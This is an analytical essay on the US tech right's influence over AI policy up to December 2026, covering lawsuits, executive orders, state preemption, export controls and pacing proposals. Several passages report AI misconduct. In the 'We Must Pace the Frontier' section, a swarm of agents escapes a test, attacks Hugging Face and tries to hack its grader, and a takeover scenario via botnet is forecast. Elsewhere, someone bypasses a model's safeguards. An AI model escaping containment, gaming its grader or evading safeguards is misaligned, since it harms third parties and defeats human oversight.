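Musk put $38 million into OpenAI in its first years. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reported that he later accused Altman and Brockman of turning a charity into a business without his knowledge. He first sued in February 2024, dropped that case, and sued again in federal court in August.

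Musk's case against OpenAI came to trial in Oakland, California, in April 2026. On 18 May, after three weeks of testimony, the nine jurors took two hours to reject his claims. According to Goldman (2026), in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*, they decided only that he had sued too late, so nobody has ruled on whether OpenAI wronged him.

The time limits are three years for breach of charitable trust and two years for unjust enrichment, according to the Free Press Journal. Because Musk filed the federal case in August 2024, he could win on the first claim only if he had no reason to discover the alleged breach before August 2021. The jury's verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it at once. Musk said he would appeal. The judge suggested that an appeal would be difficult because when he found out is a question of fact, and said there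 was "a substantial amount of evidence" for the jury's answer, according to Fortune (2026).

According to The Next Web's *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit*, OpenAI's lawyers called the suit a tactic to slow a competitor, which Musk denied. Their suspicion has some support. In February 2025, while the case was under way, Musk led a $97.4 billion bid for the non-profit that controlled OpenAI, and xAI had dropped its own public benefit corporation status by May 2024. But xAI was never a charity and took no donations, so Musk could object to OpenAI's conduct without hypocrisy.

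The two sides in court were fairly close politically. Brockman, whom Musk accused of enriching himself at a charity's expense, had become one of Trump's largest donors eight months before the verdict.

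## What has the Tech Right obtained from the US government?

The Tech Right has obtained senior government jobs, the repeal of Biden's AI order and a national plan that favours fast development. Its donors also campaigned for a federal law that would override state AI laws, but they have not obtained it. In June 2026 the administration that the Tech Right helped to elect restricted the newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

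### How did its members gain influence?

The group gained its most direct influence through appointments. Sacks advised Trump on AI and cryptocurrency from the start of the term. Sriram Krishnan, until then a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, became the senior White House policy adviser on AI. Michael Kratsios, once Thiel's chief of staff, became the president's science adviser and head of the Office of Science and Technology Policy. Scott Kupor, Andreessen Horowitz's longtime managing partner, took over the Office of Personnel Management, which oversees the federal workforce.

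Some members of the Tech Right wrote policy themselves. On 23 January 2025 Trump ordered his science adviser, his AI and crypto adviser and his national security adviser to produce a national AI plan within 180 days (Federal Register, 2025). In December he told Sacks and Kratsios to draft a federal law that would replace state AI laws.

It is hard to show that the Tech Right caused decisions Trump would not otherwise have made. For example, he promised to cancel Biden's executive order on AI at a rally in December 2023, seven months before Musk, Andreessen and Horowitz endorsed him. Their support can't explain the promise, though it may have made him more eager to keep it.

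Donations are even weaker evidence of what the Tech Right has obtained. Andreessen and Horowitz said in 2024 that they would back any candidate who supported start-ups, but Techdirt's *VC Bros Claimed They Backed Trump To Protect AI* (2026) argues that they really wanted access and power. Officials do seem to take donors' calls. But Leading the Future, the super PAC network that Andreessen, Horowitz and Brockman fund, had more than $100 million by late 2025, according to Mint, and Congress still hasn't passed the law the network wants.

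### Who stopped the order of May 2026?

The best-documented case of influence concerns an order that Trump was due to sign on 21 May 2026. Officials were worried about Mythos, an Anthropic model that could find and exploit security flaws in software. Under the draft, developers would have given the government access to their most capable models for up to 90 days before launch. Taking part was voluntary, and the draft expressly ruled out compulsory licensing (Görgen 2026, *Trump Abandons 'FDA for AI' Proposal*).

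Trump cancelled the ceremony for signing an executive order on AI a few hours before it was due to start, when some of the invited executives were already on their way. He said America was leading China and he didn't want to do "anything that's going to get in the way of that lead" (Binkley (2026), in *Trump says he's postponing signing an executive order on AI*).

Sacks probably persuaded Trump to pull the AI safety order. The Decoder's *Trump pulls AI safety order after last-minute calls*, citing the Washington Post and Politico, reports that Kratsios and two other officials had briefed Sacks on the draft and that he had signalled he could accept it. Late the night before the planned signing, he began to object that a voluntary system could become compulsory in practice and that a later administration might abuse it. In the morning he phoned Trump without telling even his own staff. By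 then news reports were calling him the former AI adviser, although an official had said in March that he would keep the role.

The evidence about Musk is less clear. The Post's anonymous sources named him and Zuckerberg among the technology leaders who warned Trump that the order could hold back AI. Musk replied that he had spoken to Trump only after the decision and "didn't know" what the order contained, according to the Greek news site Enikos, which relayed the Post's story. One of the Post's sources said Trump decided to postpone the signing after talking to Sacks and others, then spoke to Musk and Zuckerberg, and only afterwards told his staff that the order could not go ahead. If that is right, Musk may be telling the truth, but his call may still have strengthened Trump's decision to postpone.

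Trump signed a revised version on 2 June, only 12 days later. The Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) has the full text. Its main provisions on new models are these:

- The director of the National Security Agency decides which models have enough hacking ability to count as "covered frontier models", using a classified test.
- Developers may give the government access to those models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners.
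- Nothing in that section of the order authorises a compulsory licence or approval for new models.

The review period had therefore shrunk by two-thirds. Sacks was not solely responsible, because some companies had been pressing for a 14-day period, and the ban on licensing was already in the draft he stopped. His phone call shows that one member of the group could halt a presidential order overnight, but the call had much less effect on the final policy.

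### What did the orders of 2025 require?

Biden's order used the Defense Production Act, a law from the Korean War, to require test reports. The reporting threshold was 10²⁶ calculations in training, which no known model had reached when he signed the order. Trump cancelled it on his first day in office, 20 January 2025, and put no other testing duty in its place. The voluntary scheme of June 2026 brought back part of the idea, but the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that it could leave gaps if major developers decline to join.

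In July 2025, Trump published the AI Action Plan, which Sacks and Kratsios had helped to write. It contains more than 90 recommendations to federal agencies and has no legal force of its own. The plan called on agencies to find and remove rules that held AI back, speed up permits for data centres, encourage open models, and consider a state's AI laws when deciding whether to give that state AI-related funding. All of this suited the Tech Right. But the plan also called for federal testing of frontier models for national security risks, and for research into how AI systems work and how to control them, which safety-focused labs had wanted too.

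On the same day Trump signed an order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which sets two conditions for the language models that federal agencies buy. The first, "truth-seeking", requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully and admit uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete. The second, "ideological neutrality", bars developers from deliberately building partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. A company can meet the second condition partly by disclosing its system prompt. If a model doesn't meet the terms, the agency can end the contract and charge the supplier for removing the model.

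The order closely matches Sacks's concerns. Mint reported in late 2025 that he seemed most worried about left-wing bias in language models, and that some people in the industry suspected this was a cover for minimal regulation. The order restricts only what companies sell to the federal government, though a company that wants federal contracts may find it easier to train one model for all its customers.

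xAI itself uses the phrase "truth-seeking", but the condition could cause trouble for the company. If a federal agency repeated Timoneda's experiment and found that Grok played down climate change when answering sceptics, it could reasonably argue that the model was not answering truthfully.

### Did selling chips to China help the Tech Right?

The Trump administration loosened the rules on exporting AI chips. In May 2025 it scrapped a Biden rule that would have capped sales to most of the world. In December it agreed to let Nvidia sell approved Chinese customers the H200, a powerful chip that Biden's controls had kept out of China.

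*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026) reports that the H200 decision followed months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Huang, who had cultivated a close relationship with Trump. It attributes no part of the decision to the Tech Right. Sacks did publicly defend selling to China, arguing that Chinese companies would otherwise turn to Huawei, which would use the revenue to catch up with Nvidia.

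His argument is hard to reconcile with Andreessen's warning about Chinese dominance. By 11 May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved sales of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers, more than twice the number of GPUs in Anthropic's first contract with SpaceX. If a lack of computing power is holding Chinese laboratories back, sales on that scale would help them catch up. But if Huawei could soon supply them anyway, refusing to sell would cost American companies money and achieve little. Members of the Tech Right who agree that America must win the race disagree about whether to sell.

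The sales had little effect. None of the approved chips had reached China by May, and Nvidia said it had since stopped H200 shipments to China. On 16 November the Commerce Department acted against a loophole that let Chinese developers rent restricted chips in data centres abroad. Republican and Democratic leaders in the House have supported adding chip restrictions to the annual defence bill.

### The campaign to override state AI laws

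Preemption means a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. Sacks, who supports it, complained of 1,000 state bills and blamed a "doomer-industrial complex". The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, counted 1,134 bills in 2025, but states enacted only 131, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The group also estimated that preemption would improve federal finances by about $600 billion through 2035. Most of that is tax revenue from faster adoption of AI, and the group assumed the speed of adoption.

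Republicans first tried to block state AI laws by putting a ten-year moratorium on them into Trump's tax and spending bill. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it, by which time even senators who liked the idea had decided it would fail.

Trump tried again with an executive order on 11 December 2025. In the order, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he argues that state laws create a patchwork of 50 regimes, that some push ideological bias into models, and that some regulate business outside the state's borders. A president can't repeal a state law, so Trump used lawsuits and funding instead. He told the Justice Department to set up a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court. He also barred states with "onerous" AI laws from receiving the money left over from a $42 billion broadband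 programme after they have paid for building networks.

The order doesn't give the task force a legal basis for its lawsuits. The task force has to show that a state law conflicts with the Constitution or a federal law, and Congress has passed very few laws about AI. Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center, has argued from the beginning that the president has no power to eliminate state laws.

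The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, has offered one possible basis for overriding state AI laws. On 1 July 2026 it voted 2 to 0 to seek comments on a policy statement under which federal law would override a law like Colorado's wherever the two conflict (Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026)). The argument is that federal law bans deception, so a state can't force a model to give false answers. This works only if the state law requires falsehoods. Colorado's 2024 law required companies to take reasonable care that AI did not discriminate in decisions on matters such as jobs, loans and housing. A lender could often comply by changing how it uses a model, without making the model say anything untrue.

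#### xAI's lawsuits

xAI sued Colorado over that law, and so did the Justice Department. Before any court had ruled, the state replaced it. On 14 May 2026 Governor Jared Polis signed a new version based mainly on telling people when AI is involved, and Butler's group complained that it dropped many important safety and testing requirements.

Colorado's weakening of the law looks like a victory for xAI, and the lawsuits probably added to the pressure, but the state might well have done it without being sued. Polis had expressed doubts about the original law when he signed it in 2024, and the legislature had already postponed it once.

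In its suit over California's training-data law, xAI argues that disclosure would give away trade secrets and that the state is forcing it to speak.

#### Where preemption stands now

In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". On 4 June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft that would have overridden state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). In July they introduced the FRONTIER Act, which applies only to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, the threshold Biden had used. As introduced, it would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers for risk reporting, outside audits and incident reports. States could still regulate businesses that use AI, protect children and set terms for their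 own purchases.

On 19 November Trahan proposed turning the bill into a federal minimum, or "floor", which moved it away from what the Tech Right wanted. If the federal law required an audit every two years and California required one every year, California's rule could be void under the July bill but would survive under the November version. For an opponent of regulation, this would be worse than no bill, because companies would have to follow a new national law as well as the stricter state laws.

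Trahan may go ahead without Obernolte, and she will be in the stronger position, since Lau and colleagues report that Democrats won majorities in both the House and the Senate in November. Governors of both parties have also asked Congress to preserve states' authority to protect consumers, workers and children, according to PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework*. Neither the Justice Department's task force nor the FTC's theory had led to a court ruling by the end of November.

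Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, thinks even a temporary override goes too far. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," he said at a debate on 1 December (Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). Matt Schruers, the industry's representative at the event, said the goal was a consistent national approach rather than preemption in itself, which is a softer position than the ten-year ban of 2025.

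### Did supporters get a "decel" president?

404 Media's *Big Tech Backed Trump for Acceleration. They Got a Decel President Instead* mocks the accelerationists for supporting Trump. In e/acc slang, a "decel" is someone who wants to slow technology down. Trump's own supporters complained mainly about two federal actions in June 2026, one against Anthropic and one involving OpenAI.

#### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

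Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model. Fable 5 was on general sale with strong safeguards, while a smaller group of customers could use Mythos 5 with some of the safeguards removed. At 5.21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a US government directive to stop all foreign nationals from using either version, including those living in the United States and those employed by Anthropic. Anthropic then switched off both models for everyone, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026).

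Anthropic suspended access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 because of a US government directive. A US official confirmed that the directive came from the Commerce Department, and National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls it the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model. The directive did not mention American users, but Anthropic cut them off too because it saw no other way to be sure of complying immediately.

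The reason for the directive is less certain, because most of what outsiders know comes from Anthropic. The company said the government believed someone had found a way round Fable's safeguards. Anthropic said it had seen a demonstration in which the method uncovered a few minor, already known flaws, and that other companies' models could find them without bypassing safeguards. It warned that applying the same standard to everyone would stop nearly all new frontier model releases (Aydoğan Ağlarcı (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable 5, Mythos 5 after US directive*). Anthropic had an interest in making the problem sound small, but the government's letter gave no details, so outsiders could not check whether the danger justified the order.

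The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June. According to the Center for AI Safety's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*, Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks in the models, work with the government on future releases and report malicious activity.

The order Trump had signed ten days before the suspension did not prevent any of this. Its ban on licensing provides only that nothing in that section creates a licensing power, so the Commerce Department could still use the power it already had under export law. A company reading the order might have wrongly concluded that it was free to release a model.

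#### OpenAI's delayed release

Later in June, two White House offices asked OpenAI to release its next model, GPT-5.6, only to government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that this was the first time the government had asked an American company to restrict a model before its launch. One of the two offices was the Office of Science and Technology Policy, which is headed by Kratsios, a Tech Right appointee.

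OpenAI agreed, but said this kind of approval should not become normal. Altman hoped for a wider release a couple of weeks later. A source told Axios that the administration was acting because GPT-5.6 was as capable as Mythos, and had not decided to take a stricter approach in general.

#### Were the complaints fair?

Sacks reminded his followers that Trump had promised to win the AI race by being pro-innovation, and wrote, "We deviate from that strategy at our peril" (Axios, *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies*, 2026). Other executives who had supported deregulation told Politico that the crackdown was worse than anything Biden had proposed (Constantin, *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation*, 2026). About 50 technology workers held a "Freedom of Intelligence" rally in San Francisco on the evening the Fable ban ended, according to Mint's *The Anthropic Fable ban is over*.

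They had a good case against the method. Biden's order told every developer in advance what to report and when, whereas in June 2026 Anthropic learned of the rule on a Friday evening, after it had already broken it. The controls also clashed with Trump's own programme, launched in July 2025, to sell complete American AI systems to allies. A foreign customer who saw Washington switch off a model overnight would have good reason to look for a supplier elsewhere.

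"Decel" is still the wrong word for Trump. Both restrictions concerned hacking, and the one on Fable lasted less than three weeks. In May he had cancelled a voluntary review because it might slow the industry, and in September he rejected calls for pacing. Programmable Mutter's *What the Anthropic fight says about AI regulation* gives a better description, from the sociologist Alondra Nelson. In her view, the administration still regulates AI but has replaced public rule-making with case-by-case decisions by officials, through trade controls, stakes in companies and pressure on the states.

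Some observers saw the Fable order as punishment for Anthropic, which the administration had fought before. The request to OpenAI is evidence against this view, because OpenAI's president was one of Trump's largest donors. But Anthropic received an order and OpenAI a request, so favouritism may have affected how the government treated each company even if the security concern was real.

### The Accord and the Super Intelligence Force

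During the summer, officials drafted an order for a self-regulatory body for frontier developers, similar to the one that polices American stockbrokers. The draft stalled, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*.

On 29 September Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a looser agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised to have independent auditors check whether their systems work as the designers intended, and to try to keep their AI from hacking into other systems in unintended ways (Hindustan Times, *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*). At the event Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them (Robles 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive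 order and industry accord*).

*‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) collects reports that Zuckerberg had suggested the Accord to Trump at a state dinner for China's president and then drafted it. Microsoft and Amazon attended the signing but did not sign. If the reports are right, one of the regulated companies wrote its own rules, which is what Sacks had accused Anthropic of trying to do.

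The Accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. Outside audits of company accounts work fairly well because the law says what accounts must contain and punishes companies that lie in them. No such law supports an AI auditor working under the Accord, and a company can ignore findings it dislikes. The Tech Right can easily accept this arrangement because it lets each company choose how fast to develop AI.

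An order issued the same day, which renamed AI "super intelligence", changes very little. It applies to letters, websites, reports and other federal documents, but not to statutes, which still refer to artificial intelligence. Eastern Eye's *Trump’s AI power move* reports that the order also calls for a proposed federal definition of super intelligence. That could matter if Congress later used the definition to decide which companies a law covers.

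On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal AI policy. The Tech Right is well represented on it, but Clayton, an intelligence chief who used to regulate Wall Street, leads it. Kupor and Emil Michael, a former Uber executive who runs research at the Pentagon, are two of its three vice-chairs. Vance is also a member, and Sacks takes part from outside.

The Force has 120 days to report on the risks of AI and the possible harm from overregulation. According to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, its charter also raises the question of whether the law should require labs to tell the government about security breaches and attempts to bypass their safeguards. Such a requirement would be the first mandatory federal safety duty for AI developers since Trump cancelled Biden's order. Clayton told the Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not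 being first is high", which suggests he won't recommend much that would slow the companies down (STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026)).

### What has it won and lost?

The table gives the position in early December 2026.

| Aim | What happened | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Repeal of Biden's AI order | Trump cancelled it on his first day | Won |
| A federal plan for fast AI development | The AI Action Plan of July 2025 | Won |
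| An end to "woke AI" in government | Conditions on the models that federal agencies buy | Won, for federal purchases only |
| Freedom to release models without approval | The June 2026 order rules out licensing, but the government suspended one company's models and delayed another's | Partly won |
| Freer chip exports | Looser rules in 2025, tighter ones in late 2026 | Partly won, though members disagree about China |
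| Removal of burdensome state laws | Colorado weakened its law, but no court has struck one down at the task force's request | Partly won |
| A federal law overriding state AI laws | The Senate rejected it 99 to 1, and the leading House bill would now protect stricter state laws | Lost so far |

The group did better on some of its other interests. The Securities and Exchange Commission dropped its case against the crypto exchange Coinbase in February 2025, and in July Trump signed a law giving some digital currencies the clear legal status their investors had wanted. Biden's proposed minimum tax on the very rich never became law.

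Commentators disagree about the Tech Right's overall record. Ehrett (2026) writes in *The Tech–Trad Alliance* that technology's priorities are "firmly in the driver's seat" in the executive branch. Even before the June restrictions, Leicht wrote in *Failing the Future* (April 2026) that the Tech Right had "mostly held a draw" in domestic politics. Ehrett compares the group with social conservatives, who got less from Trump, whereas Leicht compares its record with its own hopes.

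Leicht's standard is the better one here, and his verdict seems about right. The group has done well where Trump could act alone and badly where it needed votes in Congress. Almost all of its gains on AI are executive orders or agency decisions, which makes them fragile. The next president could cancel the orders on the first day in office, as Trump did with Biden's.

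## What do the Tech Right and the safety-focused labs disagree about?

David Sacks and Dario Amodei both accept that people could lose control of a superintelligence. Freedom Bunker recounts that Sacks called this a legitimate worry on a May 2025 episode of *All-In*, where he also accused Anthropic of chasing headlines with the most sensational version of each risk. The two men disagree about how close the danger is and who should be able to make a company wait. Sacks would leave the decision to the companies, their customers and the courts, while Amodei wants a government agency to have the final say.

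### The regulatory-capture charge

On 13 October 2025 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic and then its head of policy, published the essay *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*. He compared humanity to a child who sees frightening shapes in a dark bedroom, then turns on the light and finds clothes on a chair. But people who look closely at today's AI, he wrote, find a real creature that nobody fully understands. He was both hopeful about the technology and deeply afraid of it.

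Sacks answered the next day by accusing Anthropic of regulatory capture. He also blamed the company for the rush of state AI bills, which he thought was hurting start-ups. The idea behind the charge goes back to the economist George Stigler, who argued in 1971 that industries usually acquire the regulation that governs them. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* applies his argument to the AI companies. An established company can afford lawyers and testers, so it may welcome a rule that a newcomer can't afford to follow.

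Amodei replied on 21 October that Anthropic agreed with much of Trump's AI plan and had backed California's transparency law, SB 53, because Congress hadn't passed a national standard. He pointed out that the law exempts companies with less than $500 million in revenue from its main duties. He also saw no reason for Anthropic to want to harm start-ups, which were among its most important customers.

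### Who would pay for Anthropic's rules?

In June 2026, Anthropic proposed stricter rules, described in The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. They would apply only to developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ calculations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. These developers would have to publish a risk report at least every six months, report serious security incidents within 15 days and hire an independent evaluator. A government agency could block a model that posed an unacceptable risk.

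A start-up that rents Claude to build a legal assistant would have no duties under these rules, though it would be affected indirectly if testing delayed the models it rents. The direct cost of compliance would fall on a handful of very large companies, probably including xAI and certainly including Anthropic.

The rules would still be harder on some large companies than on others. If compliance cost $50 million a year, a developer that had just reached $500 million in revenue would spend a tenth of it on compliance, while one with $50 billion would spend a thousandth. So the threshold protects small companies, but the burden relative to revenue is heaviest for a challenger that has just crossed it. Dave Karpf, who is critical of the whole industry, writes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) that Amodei wants the government to require testing that Anthropic already does. That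 would also make the rules cheaper for Anthropic to follow.

Other parts of Anthropic's position don't fit the charge well. A company trying to capture its regulator would normally want one weak national law that overrode stricter state laws and protected it from lawsuits. In November 2026 Amodei asked for nearly the opposite. According to passages quoted in thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he wanted federal law to set a minimum that states could exceed in most areas, and said that obeying it should not protect a company from lawsuits.

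Sacks replied on X by asking whether Amodei knew what his own lobbyists had been pushing for. He had some reason to be suspicious, because Anthropic's position had changed. In June the company accepted that a federal law could override state rules on the safety functions the law covered, though its *Policy on the AI Exponential* said the override should be "surgical".

A rule that Anthropic would profit from might still be a good one. A strict braking standard would help a carmaker with excellent brakes, but it would also protect pedestrians. The accusation of regulatory capture is a reason to check the details of the rules Anthropic wants, especially the $500 million threshold.

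### The Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic

Anthropic had a $200 million contract with the Pentagon and was the first frontier developer to put its models on classified government networks. Its terms ruled out using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, ordered the department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. He met Amodei on 24 February and gave him three days to accept that language. Anthropic refused on 26 February, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

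The next day Trump and Hegseth announced that they would drop Anthropic as a military supplier. On 3 March Hegseth formally found that Claude presented "a significant supply chain risk". Three days later the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days and barred contractors from using them in defence work.

Anthropic's rivals were more accommodating. In February xAI accepted the "all lawful use" standard for Grok on classified systems. OpenAI announced a deal within hours of the ban on Anthropic. Its contract allows all lawful purposes, but OpenAI said the contract also rules out mass domestic surveillance and bars its models from directing autonomous weapons wherever law or Pentagon policy requires human control. A few days later, after criticism, OpenAI added more explicit wording about surveillance. The wording on weapons is weaker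 than Anthropic's terms were, because the Pentagon can rewrite its own policy.

Anthropic sued in two courts because the government had used two laws against it, and the results differed. In California, Judge Rita Lin set aside one of the two designations on 27 August. The law in that case concerns an "adversary" who might sabotage a system, and she held that a supplier openly enforcing its contract was not an adversary. She also found that the government had wanted "to make a public example out of Anthropic", according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

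On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The law behind it covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage "or otherwise manipulate" a product. The majority held that Anthropic manipulates Claude by training it to refuse certain tasks (National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*). The judges had no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions", but said the case depended "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it" (ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026)). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she did not think the law treats a contractor's honest and open restrictions as a supply-chain risk. Anthropic said it was considering further review.

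The majority's reading is too broad. Every developer trains its models to refuse some requests, so any of them could be a supply-chain risk. The Pentagon's practical worry is more reasonable. An army can't rely on a tool whose maker might disable part of it in the middle of a war, and Amodei, unlike the government, wasn't elected. But the Pentagon could have addressed that worry by buying from another company, without also stopping contractors from using Claude.

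The dispute reversed the usual positions, though it had little to do with how fast companies should build AI. An administration that the Tech Right helped to elect was telling a private company what it could put in its product, while the safety-focused lab defended its freedom of contract. Anthropic's principles also lost it a customer, which counts against the view that they are only a business strategy. But the loss was fairly small for a company of Anthropic's size, and it probably won the company some admirers.

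### "We Must Pace the Frontier"

Researchers had been discussing coordinated slowdowns for years. In *Coordinated pausing*, Alaga and Schuett proposed that developers test their models for dangerous abilities and pause when a model failed. Amodei thought such ideas made little sense in 2023, because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous ones. He compared studying them to experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology.

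Two developments changed his mind, according to *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published on 12 September. The first was recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build the next generation of AI. He thought this had drastically sped up progress since the summer. The second was an incident in July, when a swarm of OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents also tried to hack the program grading them. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could use a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, to take over the whole internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

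Other insiders had said before him that the industry should slow down. In July, 1,224 employees of frontier companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing AI, in a letter reproduced in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. They did not ask anyone to use the tools yet. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, went further. In a statement quoted in Sloan's *Pacing consensus* (2026), he said that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer.

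Amodei's plan has three steps:

1. Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with help from their governments.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, chiefly China.

Anthropic committed to the first step at once, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Musk replied, "Dario is right." He added that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could hold back new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. This is a much weaker proposal than Amodei's. About 95 per cent of the agents in the Hugging Face incident ran on a model that OpenAI had never released, as Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* notes, so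 holding back releases would not have prevented it.

Trump refused, calling the fear of AI a "hoax" and asking when the leaders of any industry had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them. "Whoever wins AI wins," he said. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the Chinese state newspaper Global Times saw the plan as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI.

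Sacks wrote on 13 September that nobody was stopping OpenAI and Anthropic from slowing down, because they were the frontier and could set its pace themselves. He accused them of wanting antitrust law suspended "so you can form a cartel", according to Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*. In the post, which The Tribune reproduced, he also wrote that making their preferred regulation a condition of slowing down would look like "blackmail of the public and the political system". The next day he told CBS News that Amodei should explain how he would make AI safe or let someone else run Anthropic. In the same interview he warned that China would race ahead "if we just pause all development" (Asianet Newsable), so it is hard to see how he could want the two leading American labs to slow down for very long.

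#### The speed limit

In a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, Amodei still rejects stopping AI development, because he thinks it would let authoritarian states get there first. But he wants a law requiring a company that trains a much more capable model to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve the next generation. An agency could extend the wait, and safety research would be exempt.

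The limit sets a minimum time between generations. However good AI becomes at research, a 90-day wait allows only about four generations a year, and a 60-day wait allows about six. Anthropic is trying a version on itself with a 14-day wait, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). That would still permit 26 generations a year, far more than anyone now produces, so for now it tests the procedure more than it slows development. The exemption could become a loophole, because research that makes a model more reliable often makes it more capable.

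### Is the danger near enough to act on?

In May 2025 Sacks said there was "simply no evidence" for the level of concern about losing control of AI. That was a fair challenge at the time, but some evidence emerged in July 2026, when hundreds of agents attacked a company that nobody had told them to attack. Sacks now says the fear "is becoming a panic" and that politicians have a reason to encourage it in an election season.

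The incident doesn't prove Amodei's forecast. He gives no calculation for his 6 to 12 months, and the damage in July was small. But people take precautions against many things they don't expect to happen. Suppose that slowing down would cost the industry $20 billion and that the botnet would do $300 billion of damage. Slowing down is then worth the cost if it lowers the chance of the botnet by more than 20/300, or about 7 percentage points. Someone who puts that chance at 30 per cent could easily support a slowdown, but at 5 per cent even removing the whole risk would save only $15 billion on average, so this reason alone would not be enough.

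The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor belong to neither camp. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that AI will change society over decades, as electricity did, and that the usual idea of superintelligence is incoherent. They think drastic measures against superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turns out to be an ordinary technology. They would rather make society resilient to accidents and attacks, whatever the cause.

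Their main argument, that people and businesses adopt new tools slowly, offers little reassurance about this danger, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face didn't need anyone to adopt them. Resilience is still good advice whether or not a superintelligence is coming, and it appeals to people who otherwise disagree. Anthropic, for example, says it has found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*.

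### Is product liability enough?

Sacks expects the risk of lawsuits and lost customers to keep AI companies careful. He wrote that they face "massive product-liability exposure" if their models enable a serious cyberattack, and that customers already avoid models that behave unpredictably. On this view, OpenAI had a business reason to be more careful after July and didn't need a regulator to tell it to.

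This is a sensible system for ordinary harms. A company that expects to pay for the damage it causes will spend money to prevent it, and it usually knows more about its product than an official does. The incentive fails when the damage exceeds what the company is worth. Suppose a developer worth $100 billion has a 1 per cent chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster. The expected harm is $10 billion, so society would gain if the company spent up to that much to remove the risk. But the company can't lose more than the $100 billion it has, so its own expected loss is $1 billion and it has no financial reason to spend more than that.

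Lawsuits also come after the harm, so they couldn't remedy human extinction, which would leave nobody to bring one. Victims of a cyberattack would have to show which model the attackers used and that its maker was at fault, which could take years.

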